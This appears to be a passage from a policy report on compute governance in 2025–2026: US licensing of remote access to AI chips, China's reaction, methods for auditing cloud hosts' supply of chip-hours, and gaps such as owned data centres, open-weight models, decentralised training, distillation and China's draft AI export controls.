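The Chinese foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" on 17 November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). "Long-arm jurisdiction" is Beijing's term for the United States applying its laws to dealings between other countries. The term fits a licence requirement for a Malaysian company that rents chips to a Chinese one, although the United States bases its claim to jurisdiction on the origin of the chips, not the location of the companies.

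Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry said the same day that it would take unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted. Both ministries complained that the rule departed from understandings between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, who had agreed to a trade truce in South Korea a year earlier.

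A week later, on 24 November, China's commerce ministry extended its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium, antimony and some other critical minerals to the United States. The suspension was due to end on 27 November, so China could easily have retaliated by letting the ban return, without any new announcement. That would have hurt American manufacturers, because China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium. The extension brought the suspension into line with other parts of the truce that run until 10 January.

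The extension doesn't mean China has accepted the rule. The Straits Times quotes Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, as saying that China was being patient while the United States decided what to do, and that its response would depend on the harm to Chinese companies. That harm will be hard to judge until BIS starts granting or refusing licences. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing was keeping a "re-escalation switch" in case the next American move on chips went further. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida, two months before the deadline for existing leases.

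## Checking that providers comply: certificates, supervisors and inspections, 2025 to 2026

The operator in Johor could tell BIS that it had cut its Chinese-owned tenant to 757 chips while still supplying all 1,200. Somebody would have to examine the operator's records or machines to find out, because the building would look the same from outside. The usual checks on hosts mostly cover matters other than how many chips a tenant receives.

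| Method | Who pays | What the examiner looks at | What the examiner can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private security certificate | The host | Security at the sites and services the host puts forward | Other sites, and who the customers are |
| US government cloud authorisation | The host pays the assessor, and the government pays its own reviewers | A long list of controls on the service that agencies buy | The host's commercial service, if it runs separately |
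| EU financial oversight | The host, through annual fees | Whether trouble at the host could disrupt banks and insurers | Customers and risks unconnected with finance |
| Export-control end-use check | The US government | Whether exported goods are where they should be, and in permitted use | Who uses the chips over a network |

### Certificates and government authorisation

Large hosts commonly hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Many also have a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the host's controls. In the more demanding version, the accountants test samples from a period of several months. For example, they might check whether 25 employees who left in that period promptly lost their logins.

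The provider hires the auditor and decides what the audit covers. It can have some data centres certified and not others, and a SOC 2 report can leave out suppliers, including a landlord whose guards control entry to the building. Customers usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement to read the report, so the public typically knows only that it exists.

These reports are useful to a start-up that can't send its own inspectors, and they catch ordinary carelessness. But neither standard covers whether a host rents chips to companies that the United States restricts. The standards also don't require a defence against a determined state, so a host could pass both and still be well below RAND's SL4.

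The US government requires more before its agencies use a cloud service. Under FedRAMP High, the level the Diffusion Rule adopted, an accredited assessor tests about 400 controls. Officials then read the results and decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Because they can reject a weak report, the process is stricter than a private certificate, but the provider still normally chooses and pays the assessor.

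Officials can also approve a service without knowing something important about it, because an assessor who tests a provider's description of its own system can easily overlook what the provider left out. In July 2025 Microsoft stopped using engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud, after the news organisation ProPublica revealed the practice. American "escorts" had entered the engineers' commands, often without the expertise to judge whether a command was safe. Microsoft had told the department about the escorts in its security plan, but had not mentioned China.

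### Financial supervisors in the EU and Britain

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets financial supervisors examine some cloud providers directly, because many banks depend on the same few companies. Financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents under the act for 2025, and nearly a third began with failures at outside suppliers, according to A&O Shearman's *ESAs 2025 report on major ICT-related incidents*.

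Three EU authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, jointly decide which suppliers are critical. They consider how much of the financial system relies on a supplier and how easily its customers could replace it. On 18 November 2025 they named 19 companies. FStech's *EU names 19 ‘critical’ tech providers under DORA* lists the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and IBM among them. The 19 also include Oracle, SAP and two large data-centre landlords, Equinix and Digital Realty. They do not include CoreWeave or the other young AI clouds, because banks depend on them much less.

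The banking authority leads the oversight of all 19 providers, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026). As lead overseer, it can demand any relevant document, summon a provider's managers for explanations and copy records. Its inspectors can enter offices and data centres, and seal rooms or files while they work. They normally give notice, unless a warning would defeat the purpose of the visit.

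A host that refuses to give information or admit inspectors can owe up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for at most six months. A company with sales of €36.5 billion a year would owe up to €1 million a day, or about €180 million in all. The penalty doesn't apply to a host that cooperates but rejects the overseer's advice. The overseer can only recommend changes. The host has 60 days to accept them or explain why it won't, and the overseer can publicise an inadequate answer. As a last resort, national authorities can order banks to stop using the host. They would hesitate to do so because moving a bank to another cloud is slow and risky.

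The powers are weaker outside the EU. An inspector can enter a data centre in Virginia only if the host consents and the American authorities, once notified, don't object. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, reported doubts about how much control these powers give regulators over American clouds. The doubts are reasonable, because a European subsidiary may be unable to change software that its parent writes in Seattle. But the parent has a commercial reason to let inspectors in, because it wants to keep its European banks as customers.

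The authorities spent much of the first year preparing. By the end of 2025 they had drafted oversight plans for 2026 and begun setting up joint examination teams with national supervisors. They also arranged to charge the hosts fees from 2026. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials said that specialist AI developers would probably qualify as critical in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Some AI companies had expressed interest in joining the list, but the authorities have set no date, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on it.

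Britain has a similar regime under a 2023 law. The Treasury designates critical suppliers, and the Bank of England and two other financial regulators oversee them under rules in force since January 2025. A designated supplier has to report serious incidents, test its response to disruption and assess its own resilience every year. The regulators can order it to act, a stronger power than the EU overseer's recommendations. But they can do so only once the Treasury has designated the supplier, and in January 2026 a parliamentary committee complained that it had not yet designated any. That month the British regulators signed an agreement with the EU authorities to cooperate on overseeing critical suppliers.

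Financial oversight has the strongest routine powers of the four methods, and the supervisors choose their own inspectors. But they use those powers to protect the financial system. For example, they would check whether a fire at a Dublin data centre could stop card payments, but would have little reason to ask who rents the AI chips there.

### What BIS can check, and with how many people

A BIS end-use check is usually a visit to a foreign buyer. A specialist picks a shipment from trade and licensing records, and an officer arranges the visit with the American embassy and the foreign government. The officer looks for the goods, asks how the company uses them and recommends a rating. A rating of "unverified" means the officer couldn't finish the check, perhaps because the company refused or had no office at its address.

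The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after the goods had shipped. Export control officers posted abroad did about 88 per cent of the checks. In *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33*, which proposes more such officers, Kamlager-Dove (2026) counted only 11 in 2025. Each would have averaged about 147 checks a year, or nearly three a week, often in several countries and on goods ranging from machine tools to chips.

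The bureau has grown since then. Its enforcement unit had $87 million in fiscal 2025, according to Peters (2026), in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, gave the figures for 2026 and asked Congress for much more:

| BIS enforcement unit | Fiscal 2026 | Request for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Positions | 299 | 669 |
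| Enforcement officials overseas | 25 | 65 |

For the whole bureau, the request is $450 million, up from $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*.

More staff would help, but BIS has also managed its checks badly. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) covered 642 checks on exports to China and Hong Kong over five years. BIS had left 99 of them open in its system, and nobody had carried out 23 of those. Managers didn't know this until the auditors told them, partly because the system can't remind staff about overdue checks.

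The same auditors counted 174 checks in fiscal 2024 against about 1.79 million exports to China and Hong Kong, or roughly one in 10,000. That ratio makes coverage look worse than it is, since most exports are ordinary goods that don't need inspection. But BIS's methods for choosing what to check are crude, which makes the low coverage matter more. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which concerns Russia and Belarus, found that specialists were searching millions of shipping records largely by hand. Most of those interviewed did not know or use the bureau's own guidelines for picking targets. Of 157 case files, 111 lacked supporting records.

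BIS also depends on foreign governments, because its officers have no legal power to enter buildings in other countries. China's commerce ministry arranges the visits there and can delay them. In October 2022 BIS announced that if a government blocked a check on a company for 60 days, BIS would put the company on its Unverified List, which makes American exports to it harder. After another 60 days BIS could move the company to the Entity List. Checks in China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal 2022 to 238 in 2023. The threat probably contributed to the increase, although China also lifted its pandemic travel restrictions around the same time.

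Even a well-run check can miss smuggled chips. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the smugglers showed inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommend verifying the identity of everyone who guides the visit and checking that the machines work.

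An inspector who picks chips at random doesn't need to examine every one. If a tenth of the chips in a large data centre are fake, a sample of 30 has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one fake. If only 1 per cent are fake, the inspector needs a sample of about 300 for nearly the same chance.

Avellar and Grunewald also suggest checks that need fewer visits. BIS could name a few chips by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to an American embassy. Data centres already replace faulty chips, so this shouldn't disrupt them much. The embassy would need secure storage and staff who can spot a fake.

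None of these checks would have detected a lease. An officer who visited the Indonesian data centre that INF Tech used would have found the chips where they were supposed to be.

### Auditing how much computing each customer gets

BIS would have to look at the host's accounts to learn who uses the chips. Avellar and Grunewald call this a compute provisioning audit. The host first matches its logs of which customer had which chips, and when, with its bills and usage records. It then estimates the FLOP of each job from the chips, hours and utilisation.

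The host adds up each customer's jobs and compares the result with the hours it billed. Twice a year it sends the totals and supporting records to BIS or an accredited auditor. To limit the burden, the audit could cover only customers above a certain number of chip-hours in high-risk countries. Avellar and Grunewald rate the audit's effectiveness as medium, because a sophisticated company could get around it.

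Accounting for total chip-hours would make the Johor operator's lie harder to maintain. Its 4,000 H100s have 17.28 million chip-hours available in 180 days. If it hides 443 of the tenant's 1,200 chips, it must explain 1.9 million chip-hours some other way. It could record the chips as idle, but 443 busy H100s draw about 310 kilowatts, and the electricity bill would show they were in use. It could also invent a Malaysian customer, so the auditor should ask to see that customer's payments.

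Avellar and Grunewald wrote before the November 2026 rule and had in mind a possible limit on the total computing a host may sell to a customer. The rule instead limits capacity, the total power of the chips available at one time. A customer that rents 5,000 H100s for two weeks and nothing for the rest of the half-year would have more than six times the rule's threshold during those weeks, but would average only about 385 chips over the half-year, half the threshold. An audit for this rule would have to report each customer's peak as well as its total.

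The reports would also come too late to stop many training runs. A customer could begin a 90-day run in January and have its model by April, but BIS would not get the report until July. The reports would mainly deter violations, since a host that wanted to hide one and expected an audit would have to keep false records for months without a mistake.

### One customer at two hosts

Suppose BIS adopted a total limit and barred foreign hosts from selling any one customer more than 5 × 10^24 FLOP in six months. The robotics firm in Shenzhen rents H100s in Malaysia and Thailand, both times below the 758 chips that would bring the November rule into play. At 16-bit speed and 40 per cent utilisation, the honest reports would look like this:

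| | Malaysian host | Thai host | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 700 | 600 | 1,300 |
| Days | 180 | 150 | |
| Chip-hours | 3.02 million | 2.16 million | 5.18 million |
| Estimated FLOP | 4.3 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 7.4 × 10^24 |
| Share of the limit | 86 per cent | 62 per cent | 148 per cent |

Neither host has broken the limit or can see that the customer has far exceeded it. The customer would have trouble training a single model across the two sites, but it could train two models or run experiments at one site for a model at the other.

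Somebody therefore has to recognise that the two records concern the same customer and add them together. The firm might use a Malaysian subsidiary for one lease and a Thai one for the other, so each report would need to identify the ultimate parent, preferably by company registration number, because names can be spelled in different ways. The hosts would also have to calculate usage in the same way. If the Malaysian host assumed 100 per cent utilisation, it would report 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and usage under that lease alone would appear to be more than twice the limit.

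BIS could itself add up a customer's chip-hours across hosts when the half-yearly reports came in. Avellar and Grunewald propose that hosts also share information with each other, as banks do to detect fraud. If they did so monthly, they could notice the combined total while the customer was still training. American banks that register with the Treasury's financial crime unit are protected from lawsuits when they exchange information about suspected money laundering. Cloud companies have no comparable protection for sharing data on customers' chip-hours.

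Competition law is a problem because these hosts compete for the same customers. American and EU law allow some exchanges of information between rivals but treat sharing current data about customers, quantities and capacity as especially risky. If the Thai host learned how many chips the robotics firm rented in Malaysia, it could try to win the contract, or the two hosts could quietly agree to leave each other's customers alone.

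An independent clearing house would reduce the risk. Each host would report how much compute it had supplied to the customer, and the clearing house would reply only if the combined total passed the limit. The Malaysian host, which knows that it supplied 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, could still infer from an alert that the customer had bought at least another 0.7 × 10^24 elsewhere, but that is much less useful to a competitor than the full record.

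The Stored Communications Act, an American privacy law, was an obstacle to Commerce's January 2024 draft because it restricts reports to the government. It generally lets a host give basic customer records to another company, so an American host that shared totals with its competitors would mainly face legal risk under competition law. If the host sent the totals straight to BIS, the main risk would come from the privacy statute. Congress could remove that risk by authorising the reports, as it has for banks.

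The EU's data protection law covers people rather than companies, so reporting a robotics firm's total chip-hours raises few difficulties. But the names and login addresses of the firm's engineers are personal data, and a European host would need a lawful reason to pass them on, which an American reporting rule wouldn't normally provide by itself. The simplest solution is to leave out the names and addresses, since nobody needs them to add up chip-hours.

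### What an auditor needs from the host

A host can obstruct an audit without refusing it, for instance by sending a spreadsheet instead of the original logs. The auditor needs to search the logs directly and question the engineers who assign chips to customers, as well as the compliance staff. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the host supply its licences, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and its delivery records before a site visit. The auditor would take photographs marked with the time and place, and record any discrepancies for BIS to follow up.

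Companies also need to keep their logs until the audit. They often delete detailed machine logs to save space, and a log kept for 30 days is no use in a twice-yearly audit. BIS's general record-keeping rules don't cover inventory logs, although data centres with VEU approval must keep them. A host could also give the auditor a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the log later. The auditor could then tell if the host had rewritten old records just before an audit, but not whether the records were accurate in the first place.

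Access is more complicated when several companies share a site. A landlord can let an auditor into the building but usually can't open a tenant's locked cage or show the tenant's records. The host and landlord would need matching audit clauses in their contracts, much as they do for security.

An auditor can check chip-hours without opening customers' files, so the audit need not expose model weights or prompts. The logs are still commercially sensitive, but the host can replace the names of smaller customers with codes and have the auditor read the detailed logs on the host's premises, taking away only totals and suspicious cases. The auditor must be able to see the names behind a random selection of codes. Otherwise the host could disguise one restricted customer as five small ones by giving it five codes.

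Under DORA, a bank that relies on a cloud provider for important functions must have a contractual right to inspect the provider. The two can agree on another form of assurance if an inspection would affect other customers' rights.

### Who chooses the auditor

BIS can't audit every large host with its present staff, so Avellar and Grunewald want it to accredit private auditors. No such system exists yet. If hosts could choose among the accredited firms, an auditor that reported too many problems might lose its next contract. An auditor caught approving false records could lose its accreditation, but BIS would have to check auditors' work to catch this.

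Economists led by Esther Duflo tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had hired their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then reduced their emissions. Chip-hours are harder to measure again than smoke, because the auditor has to rely on old logs, but an auditor paid by the provider it audits has the same reason to be lenient.

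BIS could assign auditors to hosts in the same way and pay them from a fund that all the hosts pay into. Hosts would probably object to opening their logs to a firm they hadn't chosen, particularly one that also worked for a competitor, so BIS would have to let them reject an auditor with a conflict of interest. In the EU's oversight of critical suppliers, Amazon and Microsoft already pay the fees, while the supervisors decide who inspects them.

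## What lies beyond a provider's reach, 2025 to 2026

Even a perfect audit of the Johor operator would cover only the computing it rents out, and better record keeping by hosts would have the same limit. Some of the largest AI developers do not rent computing from anyone, and anyone can download a strong model and run it on their own machine.

### Developers that own their data centres

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which had about half of the five leading developers' computing power at the end of 2025, got most or all of it from their parent companies. If a law required hosts to check their customers, these companies would be checking themselves. Billing records don't help either, because, as Ansari notes, they don't cover machines a company runs on its own premises.

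A regulator could at least ask Nvidia how many chips it had sold to Meta. Google also designs its own AI chips, so a regulator would have to ask the manufacturers, which are mostly in Taiwan, how many of those they had made.

Regulation can instead place the duty on the developer. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply to companies that train large models, whoever owns the chips. Leading data centres are also hard to hide. Rahman (2026) points out in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that they use so much power and land that satellite images and grid monitoring reveal them.

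A government can also make the owner of any very large cluster report it, as Executive Order 14110 did before it was revoked. Ansari gives the threshold as 10^20 operations per second, which is about 101,000 H100s at dense 16-bit speed. The government learns from such a report that a cluster exists, but not what it is used to train.

An outside auditor could inspect Google's logs and electricity bills as easily as those of a host in Johor, but no paying customer would have records to compare with Google's. A chip that counted its own operations would partly make up for this, because it would work the same way whoever owned it. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat. Ansari cites an estimate that a tamper-resistant version would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years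 to spread widely. A programme starting in early 2026 would therefore finish between about 2031 and 2034.

This gap is large, but it isn't clearly growing. OpenAI and Anthropic still depend on hosts, and SpaceX has become a host itself. It is the easiest gap for a legislature to close, because only a few well-known companies train leading models on their own machines.

### Chinese chips and Chinese clouds

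When a company in Shenzhen rents Huawei chips from a Chinese cloud in Hangzhou, no American exporter or host takes part, so BIS has no one it can require to get a license. Chinese-made chips supply about a third of the computing power available to Chinese developers, according to ChinaTalk's central estimate. In theory, that is enough for more than 25 simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

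In practice many companies share those chips and also use them to serve customers. Chinese developers lease Nvidia chips abroad, which is good evidence that the domestic supply falls short. They would have little reason to do so if they could get enough comparable chips at home.

Chinese makers can partly compensate for slower chips by using more of them. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, links 384 Ascend 910C chips. On paper it outperforms a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200s, but it draws roughly four times as much power. China can build power stations quickly, so electricity probably limits it less than the output of its chip factories does.

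BIS claims jurisdiction over these chips. In May 2025 it warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips, even outside China, could break US export rules, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to design or make them. A Malaysian host that also wants Nvidia chips has to take this warning seriously, while a host in Hangzhou can ignore it.

This limit is growing, partly because each new American restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei. Ansari argues that hardware rules depend on a few companies making nearly all the leading chips, and that the period in which this holds is getting shorter. But AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) credits the American chip controls with helping to keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead so far.

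### Do strict rules drive customers away?

The three largest American clouds lost only one percentage point of combined market share in the year to the third quarter of 2026, although cloud companies have warned for years that American rules would send their customers to foreign competitors. This small loss is weak evidence about the effect of strict rules, because few were in force. Commerce never finished its 2024 plan for identity checks, so nobody found out whether foreign customers would have left to avoid them. The November 2026 rule is too new to have affected the figures.

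Customers that lost a service, or expected to, are better examples. Nayara Energy and the International Criminal Court both turned from Microsoft to other suppliers, but they were replacing office services, which many companies offer. Far fewer companies can supply a developer that needs 30,000 of the newest AI chips.

Chinese AI companies that rent computing power abroad have mostly looked for American hardware in other countries instead of giving it up. The chip market inside China changed much more. Nvidia's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company's share there had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. American export controls were the main cause, but Beijing had also been discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's chips.

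Restrictions drive away the customers they target, which is partly their purpose. There is little evidence that ordinary customers leave because of paperwork. A hospital in Brazil might still avoid an American cloud for fear that the US government could one day cut off its access, and sanctions on an international court make that fear more reasonable.

### Models that anyone can download

A host can refuse to run a model only when someone asks the host to run it. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can use the model however they like, including for cyberattacks, as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot publish strong models that compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's at lower prices.

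The computing power needed to run one can be quite small. The main requirement is enough memory to hold the weights:

Memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

At 4 bits per weight, a model with 30 billion weights takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop. A model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes and fits on one server with eight H100s. That server has about 1 per cent of the computing power at which the November 2026 rule applies, and a company could buy one and run the model without a host.

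A chatbot with a hundred million users, however, needs many chips, because one server can answer only a limited number of people at a time. Its operator would normally have to rent them or build a conspicuous data centre, as would anyone who wants to run thousands of AI agents at once. Rules on hosts can therefore still reach a nationwide propaganda campaign or hacking on a huge scale, but they offer almost no protection against a small, skilled group that wants a model's help with a single attack.

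Ansari cites research arguing that regulating only the largest clouds would leave the use of downloadable models ungoverned. The developer is the better target, because it can test a model for dangerous abilities before publishing it. Once it is published, neither the developer nor a regulator can recall the copies. Controls on such models therefore have to apply before publication, in every country where capable developers work.

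Downloadable models are the fastest-growing limit on what providers can control. The best ones trail the best closed models by months, not years, and a dangerous model stays available once it is out. Ansari also notes that developers can compress abilities that used to need a cloud into models small enough for consumer hardware. Each time that happens, a cloud provider's refusal to host becomes less effective.

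### Training spread over many sites

Large developers sometimes train one model in several data centres because a single site can't supply enough power. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) says that developers had already produced several leading models this way, and cites work by Google's Gemini team and OpenAI. Rahman describes a 2025 study that found it technically feasible to connect 23 large data centres with 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. Together they would draw 10 gigawatts, enough for about 7 million H100s, which is more than the five leading developers had in total at the end of 2025.

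Projects like these would be hard to hide, because every site would be a large data centre and one company would direct the work. If several hosts owned the sites, someone would have to add up their records, as with any customer that uses more than one host.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* uses "decentralised" for a different arrangement, in which many participants train a model together over the internet and nobody controls the whole run. If this worked at the largest scale, regulators would have no host to inspect and no single company to fine. The paper also describes benefits, including less concentration of power and a way to learn from private data without collecting it in one place.

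Covenant-72B, released in 2026, is probably the largest model trained in such a run. With 72 billion weights, it is small by current standards. A common rule of thumb for efficient training, 20 tokens of text per weight, implies about 6 × 10^23 FLOP for a model of that size, or 0.6 per cent of a 10^26 run. But its chips spent 94.5 per cent of the run computing, according to Rahman, which shows that slow connections need not waste much time.

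Nobody has demonstrated a decentralised training run near the frontier, so its cost can only be modelled. Rahman estimates that reaching 10^25 FLOP over ordinary internet connections would cost about three times as much as in a single cluster. The penalty grows steeply for larger runs. With very small sites, a run ten times larger would need over 100 times as much spending on hardware, and would produce a model no better than one trained in one place with about a fifth of the computing. Larger sites reduce the penalty but are easier to find.

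A well-funded developer might pay three times as much to escape a rule, so Rahman's result weakens thresholds around 10^25 FLOP but leaves the case for regulating the largest runs mostly intact. Rahman recommends tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, examining companies' accounts and registering clusters by memory as well as speed. All of these put duties on people other than hosts. The techniques are improving and Google is among the companies working on them, so the modelled costs will probably fall.

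### Learning from a rival's answers

A developer can also improve its model by training it on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. This requires an account with the stronger model's provider, but no access to the model's weights. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" and recommended defences to American companies, according to China's Ministry of Commerce in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026).

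Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. A company that only rents out the chips can't tell these requests from any others. The average was under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy office worker might have in a few months. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 32 billion. That is tiny compared with the trillions used to train a large model, and measuring power use or chip-hours would not reveal it.

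Sources disagree about how much difference distillation makes. In November 2026 Reuters quoted an unnamed US official who said Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. The second view seems more likely, since those developers also have able researchers and many rented chips. The American developers and agencies making the accusations also have an interest in the first view.

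A company that distills another company's model still needs chips to train its own, so limits on renting them still have some use. But if distillation lets it reach the same ability with less computing, it can train a more capable model while staying under a fixed threshold such as 758 H100s.

The developer and any managed platform that runs its model are much better placed to act than a chip host, because they see the requests and can compare accounts. They can check who customers are, limit heavy use and look for many accounts asking similar questions. These measures also inconvenience honest customers, many of whom have good reasons to send a model thousands of questions.

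The US government can act directly on developers, as it did in June 2026 when a licence demand led Anthropic to shut off its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the Commerce Department's claim of jurisdiction over a model itself novel, and says BIS also asserted that giving someone access to a model is an export. That assertion is hard to reconcile with BIS's 2014 letter on online software. If the claim stands, BIS can control models in any data centre, including one the developer owns. This power is also blunt, because the June demand affected every foreign user, not only those suspected of copying.

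Distillation will probably become a bigger problem as more companies sell access to strong models, although developers have only recently begun to defend against it seriously. The outcome depends mainly on how well developers identify their own customers.

### China's draft export controls

China proposed export controls of its own on 16 October 2026. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of 14 more technologies and restrict 26, and that 23 of the 40 concern AI. These 23 include large models, AI agents and computing cluster technology.

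*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) summarises an explanation of China's draft export controls by a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. The draft would ban exports of large models trained on China's "core data" and restrict models of any size trained on "important data". For large models, it also sets thresholds of 10^26 FLOP of training, 2 trillion weights, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. The list also covers AI chip design and the high-speed links inside large clusters.

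A threshold based on the top ten adjusts as models improve, unlike a fixed number of operations. But somebody has to rank the models, and a model could drop out of the controls just because foreign companies released better ones.

The ministry exempted access through websites, apps, programming interfaces and online software, according to AsiaOne. An Indonesian bank could therefore use a restricted model on a server in Hangzhou without a Chinese export licence. The developer might need a licence to install the same model on a server in Jakarta, although the bank's staff would notice no difference.

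| | United States | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Computing clusters | Licence for chips that will serve large Chinese customers from other countries | Lists the technology for connecting large clusters |
| Using a model online | BIS claimed in June 2026 that access can be an export | Exempt |
| Sending weights abroad | No general control since the Diffusion Rule ended | Restrictions on the largest models, and a ban for those trained on core data |
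| Published models | Generally outside export rules | Outside the controls once public, with simpler licensing for open-source exports |

The US government mainly wants to keep computing power from Chinese companies, so its rule depends on who the customer is. The Chinese government wants to keep technology from leaving the country, but it also wants Chinese companies to sell as widely as possible. Under the Chinese exemptions, online services would avoid most of the customer checks that the American rule requires of hosts. The exemptions do not mention renting processors alone, so it is unclear how the draft would treat a foreign company that rented a cluster in China.

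According to a July Reuters report cited by AsiaOne, Chinese officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about going further and restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. That would have hurt the companies' sales abroad. The draft instead offers simpler licensing to Chinese companies that run their own computing centres in other countries, which should help Chinese cloud providers compete there.

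The proposed treatment of downloadable models matters more for the rest of the world. Companies have had to register certain transfers of technology since the day the draft appeared. According to the account Stan quotes, within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to publish models and license them abroad. Beijing has therefore begun to set up a check before publication, the only stage at which a government can stop a downloadable model from spreading, but so far it appears to be letting companies publish. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for openness as well as security and control, and Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance them.

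Because Chinese export law exempts online access, it also does not stop foreign developers from querying Chinese models and training on the answers.
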